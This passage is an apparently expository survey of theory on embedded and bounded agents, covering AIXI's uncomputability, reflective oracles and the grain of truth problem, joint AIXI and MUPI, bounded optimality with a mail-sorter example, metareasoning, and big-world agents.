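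When the real agent draws new random numbers, its policy acts once in the simulation and once in reality, so the client is playing against an absentminded opponent. Games with forgetful players may have no Nash equilibrium. In an example from the 2024 paper by Tewolde and colleagues, a footballer taking a penalty chooses a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, by which time she has forgotten her first choice. She can score only if the two choices match. If she favours one side, the goalkeeper will dive that way. If she picks each side with equal probability, her choices differ half the time, and she would do better to always pick the same side.

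They prove that deciding whether such a game has an exact Nash equilibrium is ∃ℝ-hard. If the answer may be wrong for games that have only an approximate equilibrium, the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems whose "yes" answers can be checked in polynomial time by an algorithm that gets instant answers to NP questions. Evidential equilibria may not exist either, and both results also hold for deciding whether one does. Causal equilibria always exist, and finding one is PPAD-complete, so it is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium in a game between players who forget nothing.

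## What is computable when the environment may be any program?

Most methods so far need a description of the environment, or at least a guarantee that it belongs to a narrow family such as MDPs. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, assumes only that the environment is some computer program. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter builds it from two older theories. Sequential decision theory gives the best policy for an agent that knows the probabilities of everything that can happen, and Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction supplies probabilities to an agent that doesn't. Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but says its major drawback is that it is uncomputable.

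### How AIXI chooses

An environment ν here is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept (an observation and a reward) after any history of actions and percepts. The next percept may depend on the whole history, so there is no Markov assumption. AIXI gives every environment a positive weight w(ν), larger for shorter programs, and predicts with the mixture

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ w(ν) ν(percepts | actions).

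It takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under ξ, assuming it will keep choosing actions this way. As percepts arrive, ξ gives more weight to the environments that assigned them higher probability. This works very well for pure prediction. If a predictor that knows the true probabilities makes E mistakes, Solomonoff's method makes at most E plus a number that grows like √E.

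The mixture has to include programs that may stop producing percepts, because no algorithm can list exactly the programs that never do. Informally, such an environment has some chance of ending.

An optimal policy exists for every environment in the class and for the mixture itself, because rewards are bounded above, discounting keeps their sum finite, and there are finitely many possible actions and percepts at each step. These conditions do not guarantee that the policy can be computed.

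### Degrees of uncomputability

In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter measure how far AIXI is from computable. They use the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts problems that no algorithm solves by how badly algorithms fail on them:

- **Computable (Δ⁰₁).** An algorithm gives the right answer and stops. If the answer is a real number, the algorithm gives it to any accuracy requested.
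- **Σ⁰₁.** An algorithm can confirm every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". The halting problem, whether a given program ever stops, is the standard example.
- **Limit-computable (Δ⁰₂).** An algorithm gives an answer that it may revise finitely often, without announcing when it has finished. It can handle the halting problem in this way by answering "no" until the program stops and "yes" from then on.
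- **Π⁰₂.** These are questions of the form "for every t, is there a k such that …?", for example whether a program halts on every input. Some of them are beyond even limit computation.
- **Δ⁰₃.** These problems are limit-computable for a machine that gets instant answers to halting questions.
- **Δ⁰₄.** These problems would be limit-computable if the machine also got instant answers to halting questions about Δ⁰₃-style machines, the ones that already have such help.

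Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit-computable, since an ordinary computer cannot even approximate anything higher. Their upper bounds for agents with an infinite, discounted horizon are:

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the environment, which never ends | Δ⁰₂ | Computable |
| AIXI, counting every reward | Δ⁰₃ | Δ⁰₂ |
| AIXI, counting rewards only in histories that never end | Δ⁰₄ | Δ⁰₃ |

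Exact optimality is one level harder to compute because of ties. An agent that knows its environment can approximate the value of each action as closely as it likes, but no approximation can establish that two actions have exactly the same value. A limit computation avoids this problem by keeping one action until the approximations prove that another is better, which can happen only finitely often. An agent that accepts an error of ε can stop much sooner and take either action.

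AIXI is one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy than an agent that knows its environment, because AIXI's predictions are themselves only limit-computable. An algorithm can approximate the mixture from below by running more programs for longer, but it can't compute how much probability further running would add.

The last row is Hutter's original definition of AIXI for infinite horizons. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the world, while a second gives 0.01 and the world continues forever with no further reward. The original AIXI chooses the second action because it ignores rewards in histories that end. Leike and Hutter's alternative counts every reward, so it chooses the first. The alternative is easier to compute and is also a better model for an agent that might be destroyed.

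### Why no AIXI is computable

Suppose a program computed AIXI's policy. A second program could then be an environment that runs the first and gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the first program would do. Once the agent does anything else, the environment gives a reward of 1 at every step.

AIXI follows its own policy, so it gets 0 forever and learns to expect 0. But everything it observes is consistent with this environment, so the environment's weight in the mixture never falls below its initial positive value, say 0.001. With values scaled between 0 and 1, deviating is therefore always worth at least 0.001. Eventually AIXI expects less than that from continuing, so it would deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its policy.

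Near-optimal policies can also be uncomputable, although Leike and Hutter prove this only for certain choices of the programming language that sets the weights. In their construction, one environment has four times the weight of the ordinary mixture. It sends the agent a signal that encodes a number n. One action then gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The other starts program n and gives a reward of 1 forever once the program has halted. If the program never halts, the agent receives no further percepts. A policy close enough to optimal must choose the second action exactly when program n halts, so an algorithm that computed this policy would solve the halting problem.

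Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), uses a similar environment for Hutter's original definition. Under that definition, staying within 1/9 of the optimum can require answering Π⁰₂ questions, so even a nearly optimal policy may not be limit-computable.

A limit computation offers little practical help in these cases. Its current answer may be wrong, and there is no computable rule for how long to wait for the right one, because such a rule would make the problem computable.

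### The grain of truth problem

AIXI is not an embedded agent. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare it to a person playing a video game, much like Demski and Garrabrant's example of Alexei. AIXI chooses its actions based on what it perceives, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

AIXI also can't consider the possibility that its world contains another agent like itself. Every environment in its class is a program, and no program computes AIXI's actions, so a world with a second AIXI has no weight in the mixture. Making the agent computable wouldn't help, because the class would then include environments that simulate the agent and punish it for whatever it does. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) observe in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a Bayesian agent usually needs to be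 more powerful than its environment, but two such agents can't each be more powerful than the other.

Game theorists know this difficulty from a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. The theorem shows that play in an infinitely repeated game approaches a Nash equilibrium if each player responds optimally to their beliefs and gives some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to what the others actually do. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

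It is easy to find small classes of policies that contain a best response to any belief about which policy in the class an agent faces. One example, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the class of policies that cooperate until some step t, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. Adding tit-for-tat to this class leaves some best responses outside it. Several impossibility theorems suggested that no large class would have this property.

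### Reflective oracles

Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the tool that solved the problem in 2015. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that use random numbers. Each question names a program, an input and a number p, and asks whether the program outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than p. The program may consult the oracle too, even about itself. In the version that Leike and colleagues use, programs output 0 or 1, and the oracle follows three rules:

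- If the probability of a 1 is greater than p, it answers "yes".
- If the probability of a 0 is greater than 1 − p, it answers "no".
- In all other cases, it may answer at random.

The third rule applies when the probability of a 1 is exactly p. It can also apply when the program might never halt, in which case the oracle in effect assigns the probability of not halting to one of the two outputs.

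A program can query a reflective oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answers "yes", the program always outputs 0, so the answer is wrong. If it always answers "no", the program always outputs 1, so that answer is wrong too. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where the rules allow a random answer. Random answers would also give consistent readings to two sensors when the first copies the second and the second reports the opposite of the first. If they query a reflective oracle about each other, each returns "yes" with probability 1/2.

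One might expect an oracle that answers questions about arbitrary programs to solve the halting problem, but its random answers hide too much for that. Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, by means of a search:

1. Put all possible questions in a list.
2. At stage k, choose a table with a probability of "yes" for each of the first k questions, rounded to a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ.
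3. Run the programs in those questions for k steps and check whether the table has broken any rule so far.
4. If it hasn't, extend it to stage k + 1. If no extension passes the check, go back and try another table.

Each stage has finitely many tables, so the search returns to each stage only finitely often and every answer eventually stops changing. The method is useless in practice. By stage 10 there are more than 10³⁰ possible tables, and ten questions about ten-step computations are not enough to plan anything.

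### Optimal policies with an oracle

The oracle also removes the problem of ties. To choose between two actions with values V₁ and V₂ between 0 and 1, the agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability (1 + V₁ − V₂)/2 and asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. If the values are 0.7 and 0.6, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes the first action. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and either answer leads to an optimal action.

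When there are several agents, each one's best policy depends on the others' policies. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, resolve this circular dependence by giving each agent's program access to its own source code and everyone else's. The program works out the environment created by the game and the other programs, then uses the oracle to choose the best action. It queries the oracle about the other programs instead of running them, so the agents don't simulate each other forever.

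Every computable multi-agent environment therefore has limit-computable policies that are each optimal given the others, even after histories that never occur. This is a better guarantee than anyone has shown for exactly optimal AIXI, as Wyeth and Hutter point out, even though the environment now contains agents as powerful as the one choosing. But the theorem does not limit running time, and Wyeth and Hutter consider the lack of computational bounds the approach's main weakness.

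The result also depends on all the agents using the same oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and if a game has several equilibria, the shared oracle in effect determines which one the agents play. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this critical assumption is hard to justify. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture.

Here too, the policies are optimal only in the narrow sense that they form a Nash equilibrium. Two copies of a program in a one-step prisoner's dilemma would both defect, although a designer choosing one program for both would make them cooperate. The environment also responds only to actions, so it can't erase an agent's memory or replace its program, as the environment in an MDPEA can.

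### Learning an unknown game

Agents that don't know each other's policies can start from a mixture over everything that programs with the oracle can compute. Both this mixture and a best response to it are computable with the oracle, so every agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth. The 2016 paper claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies to repeated games with known rewards, and Wyeth and colleagues supplied the missing proof. The earlier impossibility theorems don't apply to this class of policies, partly because its policies can randomise in ways that no deterministic policy in the class can match.

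If the agents don't know the rules of the game either, a grain of truth isn't enough. Leike and colleagues give an example using matching pennies, in which the first player wins if both choose the same side and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. The first wins two rounds in three, and either player could win every round by adapting to the other. But if each believes strongly enough from the start that any deviation leads to zero reward forever, neither deviates, so neither learns that this is false.

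Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. If all the agents do this, the probability that each is within ε of a best response approaches 1 in any computable game. Thompson sampling also has a limit-computable version.

For an embedded agent, this guarantee is weaker than it looks, because it compares the agent's policy only with the best policy available from its current situation. An agent that wrecks itself while exploring still satisfies the guarantee, since every policy is equally worthless afterwards.

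### Space-time embedded intelligence

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had already proposed a more radical change in 2012. They wanted to drop the AIXI assumptions that *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) lists as unrealistic: perfect memory, giant computational resources and the inability to modify itself. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the resulting framework. At each step, the environment may compute a new program for the agent and new hardware to run it on. The framework has no separate actions or observations, because the agent's current program πₜ serves as both. The environment produces the next program with probability ρ(πₜ₊₁ | π₁…πₜ).

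If u is the utility of a history of programs and γ is a constant discount factor, the value of that history can be written as

V(π₁…πₜ) = u(π₁…πₜ) + γ Σ ρ(πₜ₊₁ | π₁…πₜ) V(π₁…πₜ₊₁),

where the sum runs over all possible next programs. The equation contains no maximum because, as in an MDPEA, the only choice is what to install at the start. The optimal agent is the first program π₁ with the highest value V(π₁) among those of at most l bits.

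The limit l represents the hardware available for the first program. Without it, the optimal program might be infinitely long. For example, suppose the environment gives a small reward for every correct fact that the first program contains, and each reward is half the previous one. Adding one more fact to any finite program would then increase its total reward, so no finite program is optimal. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* notes that the limit is unnecessary when the environment is finite.

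With the limit on program length, an optimal program always exists because there are only finitely many candidates. If ρ and u are computable and u is bounded, a planner can find a nearly optimal program by approximating the value of each candidate. Exact questions about a program's value can still be undecidable, as with MDPEAs. The number of candidates also doubles with every extra bit of length, and the framework provides no faster method than checking them all.

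A more basic objection is that nobody knows ρ, which describes the whole universe. Orseau and Ring concede this. The framework makes no assumption about what the agent observes, so it provides no way to estimate ρ from experience. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* concludes that the framework can't be the basis of a solution for embedded agents. Wyeth and Hutter agree that it seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

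In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski and colleagues derive a limit on agent size from the setting instead of imposing one. Their environment is unbounded and can simulate any agent of bounded capacity, so it always has greater capacity than the agents inside it. This result leaves open how to find the best program for such an agent.

### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter studied a much smaller change to AIXI. The hypotheses of their agent, joint AIXI, are programs that generate both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent predicts the next percept from the history and the action it is considering.

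When AIXI considers an action, the weights of its hypotheses stay the same. Joint AIXI instead gives more weight to the hypotheses that assigned the action a higher probability, so it treats its own choice as evidence about the world.

Take Critch's prisoner's dilemma again (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 against 0 for a lone defector). Suppose the agent has two equally likely hypotheses. Under the first, the other player cooperates, and the agent itself cooperates with probability 0.9. Under the second, the other player defects, and the agent cooperates with probability 0.1. The expected rewards are:

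| | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stay at 0.5 (AIXI) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Weights depend on the action (joint AIXI) | 1.8 | 1.2 |

AIXI defects and joint AIXI cooperates. This is evidential decision theory, applied to one action at a time.

Researchers had generally assumed that such an agent would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no existing proof, so they looked for one. They considered an environment where each percept is a copy of the agent's last action. For some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never properly learns this rule, and the probability it gives to the percepts it receives shrinks towards zero as the sequence gets longer. AIXI's mixture, by contrast, keeps that probability above some positive constant, because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses.

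Joint AIXI may never produce the kind of sequence that causes this failure. That sequence is uncomputable, and an adversary chooses it specifically to mislead the predictor, whereas Joint AIXI chooses its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether Joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

The original mixture loses some probability to programs that get stuck. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that if the predictor rescales its probabilities at every step so that they add up to 1, it learns any deterministic environment that continues forever, whatever actions the agent takes. The probability it gives to the correct next percept approaches 1. They think this result is unlikely to extend to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

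Both theorems concern predictions, so they don't establish that joint AIXI's policy is good. Joint AIXI's probabilities are ratios of numbers that an algorithm can approximate from below. The methods used for AIXI should therefore give a nearly optimal version that is limit-computable, but not computable in any reasonable time.

### Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, also predicts its own behaviour. It picks the action that would be best if it then behaved as it predicts it will, so it looks only one step ahead and avoids a computationally demanding search through future plans. The original argument that Self-AIXI approaches optimal behaviour assumed that its policy belongs to the class of policies it considers. Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct a class for which this is true, but they note that the argument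 also needs a technical condition that nobody has verified for any class.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines self-prediction with evidential reasoning in a framework called MUPI. Its embedded Bayesian agents have beliefs about whole "universes", each including the agent's own policy and its environment. Such an agent can learn about others by observing itself. For example, if it comes from the same base model as another agent, its own actions are evidence about what the other will do.

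Meulemans and colleagues prove that a prior favouring short programs always makes the agent's policy informative about its environment, because a universe with two similar agents is shorter to describe than one with two unrelated agents. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, a second copy adds only a few more, while an unrelated agent may add another 1,000. The universe with the copies is then about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as any particular universe with an unrelated pair. But there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible unrelated partners, so their total weight may be comparable. The theorem guarantees some connection between the agents, but the connection may be weak.

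The framework replaces Nash equilibrium with two solution concepts. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response according to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its actions correlate with those of others. An embedded equilibrium uses the true similarities between the agents instead of these beliefs. If two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma, each correctly expects the other to make the same choice, so cooperating is rational for both.

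Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium if the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth. They again use reflective oracles to meet this condition with a class that includes every computable universe. A limit-computable oracle exists, so limit-computable versions of these agents seem possible. These versions would still face the difficulties of sharing an oracle and waiting an unknown time for its answers. In addition, no one could run a search through all computable universes.

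Convergence to a subjective equilibrium is also a modest guarantee. An agent may hold false beliefs about actions it never takes, and those beliefs can keep it from trying them. Even an agent that applies evidential reasoning correctly can choose differently from what its designer would choose in advance. Once Parfit's hitchhiker has reached the city, she knows that the driver rescued her, so her decision to pay is no longer evidence about whether he rescues her. If she reasons this way one action at a time, she keeps the money, and a driver who can predict this leaves her in the desert.

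## What can an agent with limited computation aim for instead?

AIXI and similar agents can deliberate for any length of time because their environment doesn't change until they act. An embedded agent's environment changes while it deliberates, and deliberating uses memory that it could have used for something else. The optimal policy may therefore be impossible for any program on its hardware to carry out.

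*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) illustrates this with tournament chess. A personal computer can run a program that searches to the end of the game and picks the best move, but the program may take 10⁵⁰ times too long and so lose on time.

### Bounded optimality

A policy assigns an action to every history, whether or not the agent can work the action out in time. Russell and Subramanian therefore optimise over programs instead. Let L_M be the finite set of programs that a machine M can run, and let V(l, M, E) be the value of running program l on M in environment E. A program is bounded-optimal if its value is

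max V(l, M, E) over all l in L_M.

The machine executes a limited number of instructions per time step, and the environment changes at every step even if the program hasn't yet chosen an action. V therefore includes any loss caused by slow computation. Since L_M is finite, a bounded-optimal program always exists.

The designer of an MDPEA also chooses among programs, but in Miles's model time doesn't advance until every brain has finished computing. Russell and Subramanian drop that assumption but keep another, that the environment responds only to what the program does. Their definition of bounded optimality would still make sense without this second assumption. For example, if a driver can read the hitchhiker's program, the bounded-optimal program is one that pays the driver.

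Limits on computation can also help players cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times, players with unlimited computation always defect in equilibrium. Russell and Subramanian cite a 1985 theorem by Neyman, which shows that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a finite-state machine whose number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

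### Sorting mail against the clock

Russell and Subramanian construct bounded-optimal programs for an automatic mail sorter, which reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The sorter has several reading rules, such as neural networks of different sizes, each with a running time and a probability of being right. A program is a list of rules to run in order. When the time is up or the list ends, the sorter follows the most accurate rule that has finished.

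Suppose a fast rule takes one second and is right 60% of the time, while a slow rule takes four seconds and is right 90% of the time. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1 and any other letter is worth 0. The values of three programs are:

| Time pressure | Fast rule only | Slow rule only | Fast, then slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline after 3 seconds | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Deadline after 6 seconds | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
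| Each second costs 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Each second costs 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Deadline at a random time within 10 seconds | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

With a fixed deadline, the machine need only run the most accurate rule that finishes in time. With a fixed penalty c per second, it need only run the rule with the highest accuracy minus c times its running time. Running two rules helps only when the deadline is uncertain. In the last row, the machine must act as soon as a signal marks the arrival of the next letter. The signal comes between seconds 1 and 5, when only the fast rule has finished, with probability 0.4, and after second 5 with probability 0.5. The value of running both rules is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.69.

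Russell and Subramanian prove that at least one best list has its rules in increasing order of accuracy. This leaves 2ⁿ lists to consider for n rules, but dynamic programming finds the best one in about n²L steps, where L is the total running time of all the rules. For 40 rules with running times of 1, 2, ..., 40 seconds, there are about a trillion lists, but dynamic programming takes only about 1.3 million steps.

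They simulated a sorter with 40 such networks. When an average of six letters arrived per minute, the best list earned about 7% more than the best single network on the same hardware. The list's advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable. The networks' accuracies came from a formula, so the simulation illustrates the method but doesn't show how much a real sorter would gain.

### When the deadline is unknown

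The best list depends on how likely each deadline is, which the designer may not know. Russell and Subramanian show that one program can do well for all deadlines if it runs on a somewhat faster machine.

The program works in stages, running the best program for a very short deadline, then the best program for a deadline twice as long, and so on. If the first deadline is half a second, the mail sorter runs nothing in the first stage, the fast rule in the next two, and the slow rule in the fourth. Because the deadlines double, the deadline of the latest completed stage is always more than a quarter of the time elapsed. On a machine four times as fast, the sorter therefore always has an answer at least as good as the original machine could have produced by then, even with a program designed for that exact deadline.

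In the example, the staged program does nearly as well without the faster machine. It finishes the slow rule after six seconds instead of five, and its value under the random deadline is 0.66 instead of 0.69. If time carries a fixed penalty, however, the program has no stopping criterion, so the designer must specify what accuracy is good enough.

This program is asymptotically bounded optimal. This means that, for some constant k, its worst-case value on a machine k times as fast is at least that of any other program on the original machine, in every sufficiently complex environment. Computer scientists ignore constant factors in the same way when they compare running times. Russell and Subramanian prove that an algorithm with the best possible running time, up to a constant factor, is a special case of an asymptotically bounded optimal program. But an embedded agent can't usually switch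 to hardware k times as fast, so the guarantee is of little use to it when k is large.

### The cost of finding the program

The main objection to bounded optimality is that finding the best program is itself a hard search problem. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs, a number with more than 20 million digits. The mail sorter avoids this search because its rules already exist and only need to be selected and ordered. Russell and Subramanian concede that strict bounded optimality is probably difficult to achieve with a larger set of programs. Evaluating even one candidate brain in the MDPEA with limits on memory and running time is PSPACE-hard, which supports their view.

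One reply is that the designer has to run the search only once. A week of computation is worthwhile for a sorter that will handle millions of letters. The designer doesn't need perfect information either. Russell and Subramanian consider a sorter whose rules and estimated accuracies come from training examples. If each rule is within 0.01 of the best rule with the same running time, and each estimate is within 0.01 of the truth, the resulting program loses at most 0.03 per letter.

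But this reply helps only if someone can complete the search and the agent's environment stays similar to the one the designer planned for. The sorter's letters always come from the same distribution, regardless of how it handled earlier ones. Russell and Subramanian leave open what happens when the agent itself learns. They expect that an agent whose program is too small would have to keep rewriting that program as it became obsolete.

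### Deciding how long to think

The agent can instead decide during operation whether more thinking is worthwhile, which is called metareasoning. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, a paper first presented in 2012, formulate this as an MDP. A state is the list of results that the agent's computations have produced so far. The agent can either run another computation at a cost of c, or stop and take the action that now looks best. If it runs N computations in total, the aim is to maximise the expected value of

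(value of the chosen action) − cN.

For example, suppose an agent must choose between two actions, and a success is worth 1. The first action succeeds with probability 1/2. The second succeeds with probability 1/3 or 2/3, both equally likely. The agent can simulate the second action before choosing, but each simulation subtracts 0.005 from its reward. The best policy is to keep simulating until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. This takes 3.6 simulations on average and raises the expected net reward from 0.5 to 0.532.

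Knowing the second action's true probability would be worth 1/12, so the optimal policy can't run more than 1/(12c) simulations on average, which is about 17 here. Hay and colleagues prove such a bound for all problems of this kind. They also show that a single run can last any length of time. Whenever successes and failures are equal, the agent knows no more than it did at the start, so simulating is just as worthwhile as it was then. Starting from a tie, the next two simulations cancel out with probability 4/9 (Hay and colleagues give 1/3). In about one run in 660, the agent therefore runs more simulations than the answer could justify.

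A common shortcut is to consider at most one more computation. In the example, an agent that does this stops after one simulation and earns only 0.523, because no single further result would give it a reason to change its choice. Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" policy that considers any number of further computations, but only about one action at a time. In tests with 25 actions, it did better than all the other policies they tried.

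Hay and colleagues also applied metareasoning to the Go program Pachi. Its standard method for choosing which moves to simulate, UCT, comes from problems in which every trial has real consequences, so it avoids moves that look bad. But simulating a bad move does no more harm than simulating a good one, and it may show that the move is better than it looked. The modified program estimates how much more simulation could improve its choice of move. When the estimate falls below a threshold, it stops and saves the remaining simulations for later moves. On a 9 × 9 board with 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against standard UCT. However, they chose the threshold using these same games, and UCT was not Pachi's strongest engine.

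*Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies this approach to software agents that operate graphical interfaces, which weigh the benefit of further reasoning, tool use and checking against the delay. The usual theory, as *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes it, assumes that computations have no external effects, but a tool may click buttons while it gathers information. The assumption is doubtful for embedded agents in general, because another program could read an agent's memory and react to a plan the agent is only considering.

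### The regress

Metareasoning takes computation too. Suppose an agent has one action with a known success rate and another whose success rate could be anything from 0 to 1, and each simulation reduces its utility by c. According to Hay and colleagues, the optimal policy runs at most 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, but working out the policy takes time proportional to 1/c². With c = 0.001, the agent runs at most 247 simulations, but a planner may have to consider about 31,000 combinations of successes and failures to decide when to stop. Working out the policy is worthwhile if the agent can reuse it many times, or if a simulation takes far more computation than a step of planning.

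In other cases, metareasoning is as hard as the problems it is meant to help with. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) gives the example of a newspaper company that has until 5 a.m. to improve its delivery routes in three cities. With five hours of computing time, it can save at most 2.5 units of cost, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it should spend all of them on the third city, which saves 4. Dividing the time optimally is NP-complete even if the company knows exactly how much each hour would save. The problem becomes easy if each extra hour on a city saves less than the one before.

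Conitzer and Sandholm also consider a robot at the edge of a gap that may be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. It has time for only a few tests and chooses each one after seeing the earlier results. Choosing the tests well is PSPACE-hard in general, as is planning in a finite-horizon POMDP.

They don't regard these results as an argument against metareasoning, and suggest controlling it with fast approximate methods or "meta-metareasoning", which would itself need to be controlled. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) counts the work of selecting computations as part of the agent's total work, but this doesn't make the selection any easier.

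Bounded optimality ends the regress by comparing complete programs, including their metareasoning. A program with a crude stopping rule can be bounded-optimal if every more careful rule would take too long. But the designer still has to search for that program. Every agent starts with a method of reasoning that it did not choose by reasoning, and usually nobody can prove that this method is the best one for the agent's hardware.

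### Agents in a world too big to learn

Bounded optimality assumes that the designer can find one program and leave it running. The big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton described in 2024, is that the world is much larger and more complex than the agent. The agent may then lack the capacity to learn a fixed optimal solution, and may do better by continually updating an approximate one. For example, a mail-sorting program may be too small to learn the handwriting of every town. If the letters arrive one town at a time, it can do better by relearning the handwriting in each town than by using any fixed setting.

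In the model of Lewandowski and colleagues, every agent faces this limit because it is a finite automaton inside an unbounded environment. It cannot produce some sequences of behaviour, such as those that take longer to repeat than its memory allows. If its inputs cover its whole boundary, its problem is a POMDP with infinitely many states. When one step of the agent's computation takes k steps of the environment, that boundary includes everything that could affect its internal state within those k steps. In the Game of Life, this means every cell within a distance of k.

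Instead of reward, Lewandowski and colleagues propose that the agent maximise "interactivity". Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x | y) the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. The interactivity of an agent over its next T steps is

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour),

where behaviour includes both inputs and outputs. An agent that repeats one action forever scores almost nothing, because its future is simple. Random coin flips also score almost nothing, because the past doesn't help to predict them. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from what came before.

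Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest achievable interactivity grows with the agent's capacity. They also prove that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal. This second result is weaker than it sounds, because they count any change in an automaton's internal state as learning, so an agent that stops learning can't even remember its last observation. An agent could also achieve high interactivity by repeating a long random sequence from memory, because the sequence is complex but easy to predict from the past. Interactivity is therefore a questionable measure of adaptation, and Lewandowski and colleagues call the connection between the two speculative.

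No algorithm can compute K in general, so the agent approximates interactivity using prediction errors. It plans a short sequence of actions and compares two predictors of its future behaviour, one that stays fixed and one that keeps learning. Its score is how much learning reduces the prediction error. To score well, the agent has to behave in ways that it can't yet predict but can quickly learn to predict.

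The experiments had no external environment, and the agent saw only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. Policies with deep linear networks sustained their interactivity and produced slowly changing waves. Adding layers increased the score considerably, while widening them helped only a little. Policies with standard nonlinear networks collapsed and produced actions without predictable structure.

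These networks had at most four layers and planned only ten steps ahead. Lewandowski and colleagues note that instability in their training method may partly explain the difference between the two kinds of network. The results don't show whether interactivity helps an agent earn reward. The researchers speculate that an agent with high interactivity could learn any behaviour of equal or lower interactivity, including one that maximises reward, but didn't test this.

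Other researchers keep reward as the aim and look for ways to pursue it with limited capacity. In *Look Back* (2026), several agents of equal capacity act together, so none of them is large enough to model all the others. An ordinary model has to predict what every other agent will contribute to the reward. A counterfactual model uses the contributions the agent has already observed and estimates only how the outcome would have changed if the agent had acted differently. The counterfactual models were easier to learn, even with many agents. However, the method holds the other agents' contributions fixed, so it would lead an agent to two-box in Newcomb's problem.

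A larger model may not be the best use of additional resources. The experiments in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggest that agents can cope better with environments of unfamiliar size if they group their histories into fewer abstract states. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) proposes a model in which sensing, acting and computing all have explicit limits, which the agent may be able to change. The agent is rewarded for progress in predicting what it observes and penalized for the resources it uses. It then has to decide how much capacity to acquire as well as how to use it, so its planning problem includes a choice that the designer would otherwise make.
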